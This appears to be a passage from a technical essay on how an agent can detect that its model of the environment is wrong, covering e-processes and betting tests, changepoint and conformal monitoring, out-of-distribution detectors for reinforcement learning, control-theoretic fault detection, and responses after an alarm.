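Suppose an agent controls a fleet of machines. Each fast step breaks a machine with probability p, and the plant replaces any machine that breaks. The agent considers only p = 0.02 and p = 0.08, with equal weights, but the real p is 0.3. In the first 20 fast steps, six machines break. This record is about 1,700 times as probable under 0.08 as under 0.02, so the agent becomes 99.9% certain that p = 0.08. Yet if p were 0.08, fewer than one in 250 such records would contain six or more breaks.

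If an agent runs an ordinary 5% significance test on its best model after every step, its chance of eventually rejecting the model is far higher than 5%, even when the model is true. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys tests that keep the chance of a false rejection within the chosen limit, however often the agent checks the data.

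### Betting against the set

Suppose a gambler doubts a model P and bets against it at the odds P implies. The gambler starts with wealth 1 and can't go into debt. If P is true, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises. Ville's inequality, which works like Doob's inequality in Cohen and Hutter's proof, then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

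To test a whole set, imagine a separate gambler betting against each member, all watching the same observations. Write M(P, t) for the wealth after t steps of the gambler who bets against P. An e-process is a quantity E(t) that is never negative and satisfies

E(t) ≤ M(P, t) for every P in the set and every t.

The usual choice for E(t) is the smallest of these wealths. The alarm therefore has to wait for the gambler who faces the member that is hardest to reject. If the set contains the true model, then

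probability that E(t) ever reaches 1/α ≤ α.

The same limit applies at any stopping time, so the agent can use any rule to decide when to stop and check.

For the machine, we test the claim that p is at most 0.08, and the gambler bets that p is 0.3. Each break multiplies the wealth by 0.3/0.08 = 3.75, and each safe step multiplies it by 0.7/0.92 = 0.76. The average factor is exactly 1 if p is 0.08 and below 1 if p is smaller, so the same test works for every p up to 0.08, even if p varies within that range from step to step. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20.

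The test ignores the lower end of the agent's set, 0.02, because the guarantee still holds if the machine breaks less often than that.

Two breaks bring the wealth to at most 14.1, so the alarm can't sound before the third. When p is 0.3, the alarm takes about 17 fast steps on average, and about five machines break in that time. A plant running 20 machines at once would usually have its alarm within two steps and could slow the remaining machines down. With a single irreplaceable machine, the first break ends the experiment with the wealth at 3.75 or less. A larger bet wouldn't help much, because a machine with p = 0.08 breaks on its first step 8% of the time, and sounding the alarm then would exceed the 5% limit on false alarms. The agent would need an earlier sign of trouble, such as vibration, and a model that predicts how much vibration is normal.

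At p = 0.08 the actual false-alarm rate is about 3%, because the break that triggers the alarm usually raises the wealth well above 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how a designer who commits to a fixed number of steps can lower the threshold to get earlier alarms, but the limit on false alarms may no longer hold if monitoring continues beyond that number.

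### Choosing the bet

The false-alarm limit holds even if the gambler's guess of 0.3 is wrong, but the chance of detecting a problem depends on that guess. If the real p is 0.12, slow running is already the better choice, but a gambler who bets on 0.3 tends to lose money, and the alarm has at most a 22% chance of ever sounding. Splitting the initial wealth equally between bets on 0.12 and 0.3 fixes this, and delays the alarm by only about three steps when p is 0.3.

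Even the best bet is slow when the truth lies close to the set. Shekhar (2025), in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, gives the known lower bound for independent observations, and constructs tests that match it as α shrinks:

expected time to reject the set ≥ log(1/α) / (KL divergence from the truth to the nearest member).

If the highest breakage probability in the set is 0.08, detection takes 15 steps when the true probability p is 0.3 and 314 steps when p is 0.12. In the second case, about 38 machines would have broken by the time of detection.

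*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses a related test in its theory of robust planning. The test continuously checks whether the worst-case kernel is producing the observations, averaging the bets over many alternative kernels. Rejecting that kernel doesn't refute the whole set, since another kernel in it may be the true one.

### Faults that appear late

A simple bet also reacts slowly to a change that comes after a long quiet period. Suppose p is 0.05 for 100 fast steps and then jumps to 0.3. During the quiet period, the gambler's wealth typically shrinks by a factor of about 250 million. Because this loss must be won back first, the alarm goes off about 110 steps after the jump, compared with 17 steps if p had been 0.3 from the start. After 10,000 quiet steps, the delay would be more than 9,000 steps.

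Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) solve this in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* by reserving part of the initial wealth for a new gambler at every step. The shares add up to 1, so the false-alarm limit still holds, and a gambler who starts just after the jump has lost no money on earlier bets. With the paper's shares and the bet on 0.3, the machine's alarm would take at most about 56 steps after 100 quiet steps, and about 85 after 10,000. They also prove that if a detector's chance of ever raising a false alarm has a fixed limit, its delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the change, even when both distributions are known in advance.

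Older changepoint tests avoid the growth by giving a weaker guarantee. CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence of a change but never lets the total fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset evidence of a later fault. Tests of this type usually control the average time until a false alarm, and they may be certain to raise one eventually. That can be acceptable if an alarm leads to an hour's inspection, but not if it shuts the plant permanently. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves bounds on the delay in detecting a change in the kernel of a two-state Markov chain, such as a repairable machine that is either working or broken.

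### Conformal monitoring

Conformal test martingales use the same betting idea without a model of the environment. They score each new observation by how unusual it is and rank the score among earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, every rank is equally likely, so betting on the ranks has no expected profit.

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this on prediction models for three tabular datasets, with a 1% limit on false alarms. Their monitor detected harmful changes after 116 to 190 observations on average, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that directly tracks the rate of prediction failures. When only the mix of inputs changed and predictions stayed reliable, the standard version of the monitor raised alarms, but their weighted version adapted to the new mix and did not.

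These monitors also take longer to detect changes that come late. In simulations by Liu and colleagues in which scores rose by one standard deviation, an earlier conformal method had a median detection delay of 24 observations when the change was immediate and 216 when it followed 4,000 normal observations. Their method detected the latest changes two to four times faster. When corrupted images followed 8,000 clean ones, their method took 51 images to detect the change and the earlier method took 245. Both methods kept false alarms below 5%, but the standard conformal test reached 10% with the largest reference dataset.

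That dataset matters because a fixed sample never represents normal conditions exactly. Liu and colleagues subtract a correction from each bet to account for the sampling error. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also compares new data with a frozen sample, but it reports only measured false-alarm rates because it does not prove that the limit holds when the same sample is reused. With one setting, its method detected every shift for encoder models but only 57% to 77% of shifts for decoder models.

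These methods are hard to apply to reinforcement learning because successive states are not exchangeable. The weighted theory of Prinster and colleagues allows observations to depend on earlier ones, but not on the order of those earlier ones. They added this condition after finding a counterexample to their original theorem. In an MDP the next state depends on the latest one, so order usually matters. An agent could still monitor the outcomes each time it takes a given action in a given state.

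A conformal monitor tests whether the data have changed, whereas the e-process tests whether p ≤ 0.08. A change in the data is neither necessary nor sufficient for the set to be wrong. If p has been 0.3 since the first day and the reference data come from the first week, the set is wrong but the monitor raises no alarm, because nothing has changed. If the reference data come from the original log, where p = 0.05, a rise to 0.08 can trigger the alarm even though the agent's set includes that value.

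### Prediction errors on learned dynamics

For robots and other systems with many continuous measurements, designers usually learn a model of the dynamics and watch for unexpected prediction errors. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced early benchmarks for this kind of detection and a detector that monitors the prediction errors of a recurrent neural network.

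PEDM, which Tom Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an ensemble of networks. Each network samples several predictions of the next state, and the score is the error of the closest prediction, so a high score means that no prediction was close. This resembles the rule for e-processes, in which every member of the set has to fail. Unlike a measure of how much the networks disagree, the score uses the next state that actually occurred.

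*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated lunar lander. It rated them by AUROC, here the probability that a score from a faulty run exceeds one from a clean run at the same time step, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. PEDM had the best average, 0.874. But with its alarm threshold set at the highest score seen in clean validation data, the alarm took an average of 272 steps to sound, counting runs with no alarm as the maximum of 334.

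A follow-up study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), covered 15 detectors in six environments, with four faults common to all six. It set most thresholds so that about 5% of clean steps would cause an alarm.

| Detector | AUROC | Clean steps with an alarm | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
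| ACTI (the study's own method) | 0.958 | 5.0% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 4.9% | 12.5 |
| Error of a single learned model | 0.911 | 5.0% | 11.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 4.9% | 27.1 |
| DEXTER+C (time-series features with CUSUM) | 0.900 | 4.2% | 131.8 |
| CUSUM on states | 0.740 | 5.1% | 182.5 |

The AUROC figures are better evidence than the short delays that the detectors respond to the faults, because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to each step rather than to the whole run. An alarm that sounded at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of about 20 steps without detecting anything. At that rate, a 1,000-step run with no faults would also produce about 50 false alarms.

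ACTI compares how well one model predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous one. The comparison added nothing, and Mittag and colleagues recommend a simpler version with only the forward model. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that two summary statistics matched or beat more elaborate detectors on standard benchmarks, with about 600 times less computation. Many benchmark faults evidently leave obvious traces, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a detector will catch subtle faults.

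Two faults in the lunar lander remained hard to detect. The best AUROC was 0.697 when observations arrived late and 0.636 when the dynamics changed only after one particular action. PEDM never raised an alarm in the second case. The design of a test can also make a detector look better than it is. In the follow-up study, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find a fault in fault-free runs when the test compared late steps with early ones, because their scores drift over an episode.

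### Model invalidation in control theory

Control engineers often describe noise by hard limits instead of probabilities, so a model is compatible with only some sequences of inputs and outputs. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) defines a model's behaviour as the set of all compatible sequences of a given length. If the observed sequence is not in that set, the model is false. This test gives no false alarms as long as the model and its noise limits are right.

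For example, suppose a machine's temperature should stay constant and its sensor can be off by at most 1 degree. Any two readings should then differ by at most 2 degrees. If a fault makes the temperature rise by 0.5 degrees a step, sensor errors can hide the rise for at most eight steps, so an engineer can guarantee detection within nine.

*Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls a fault T-detectable if a window of T steps is always enough to reveal it. For systems that switch between linear modes, the paper formulates fault detection as a mixed-integer linear program that standard software can solve while the system runs. According to the paper, only a limited class of systems and faults is T-detectable.

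This approach can't test whether p is at most 0.08. Any run of breaks is possible when p is positive, however improbable, so every finite record is compatible with the set. The approach can rule out a model that gives breakage zero probability, because a single break refutes it.

### What the observations cannot reveal

Some errors that cannot be detected from logged data become obvious once the agent acts. The agent that learned from 10,000 fast trips by the careful driver estimated that fast driving earns at least 0.92 on average. That estimate holds only if the road is wet on at most 1.3% of trips, but the true rate is 10%. A test that bets on a rate of 10% against 1.3% would detect the error after about 30 fast trips, roughly three of them wet.

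No test can distinguish a world outside the set from one inside it if both produce the same observations, as in the toxic gas example. A test with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore has at most a 5% chance of detecting the problem. Detectors can also miss changes in rewards. None of the 15 detectors that Mittag and colleagues compared uses the reward as an input, so a change in rewards alone left their scores exactly the same.

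An agent also learns nothing about actions it doesn't take. If it runs its machines slowly, a monitor can't detect whether running them fast has become more or less dangerous. *DARLING* (2026) addresses this with regular probing episodes. When nothing is known in advance, these cover every state, action and time step, because a change may affect just one of them. If a machine can break permanently, probing could break it, because the agent has to run it fast to find out whether that is safe.

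Larger sets make the error harder to detect. If the real p is 0.3 and the agent's set extends to p = 0.22 instead of 0.08, the minimum expected time to reject the set rises from 15 fast steps to 173. But an agent with the larger set runs slowly, so it never takes those fast steps and never detects that its set is wrong. The guarantee of 5 for running slowly still holds.

### After an alarm

After an alarm, the agent still has to decide what to do next. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates detection from adaptation, and treats a detected change as a sign that past experience should be used with caution.

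The simplest response is to fall back on a known policy, such as running the machines slowly. This assumes that whatever made the model wrong has not also affected the fallback. Slow running is worth 5 if the new machines are merely fragile at high speed, but perhaps much less if they have faulty bearings. The fallback must also work from the agent's current state, and it won't if the machine has already broken.

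Asking a person for help assumes that someone is available in time and understands the situation better than the agent does. Frequent false alarms make this response less effective because, as Mittag and colleagues warn, they train operators to ignore the alerts.

The agent can also widen its set and plan again. Ramdas and colleagues describe a principled way to do this, the confidence sequence, which keeps every value that the bets have not yet rejected. Suppose the gamblers spread their bets evenly over all possible breakage rates. After six breaks in 20 steps, the remaining values at the 95% level run from about 0.075 to 0.63, and the agent switches to slow running. Spreading the bets weakens each one, so the range still includes 0.08, which the bet aimed at 0.3 would already have rejected.

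A confidence sequence has a 95% probability of containing the true p at all steps simultaneously, so the agent can keep updating its set without starting a new test. But this guarantee assumes that a single p describes all the machines, which is false if unrecorded wear is making them fail.
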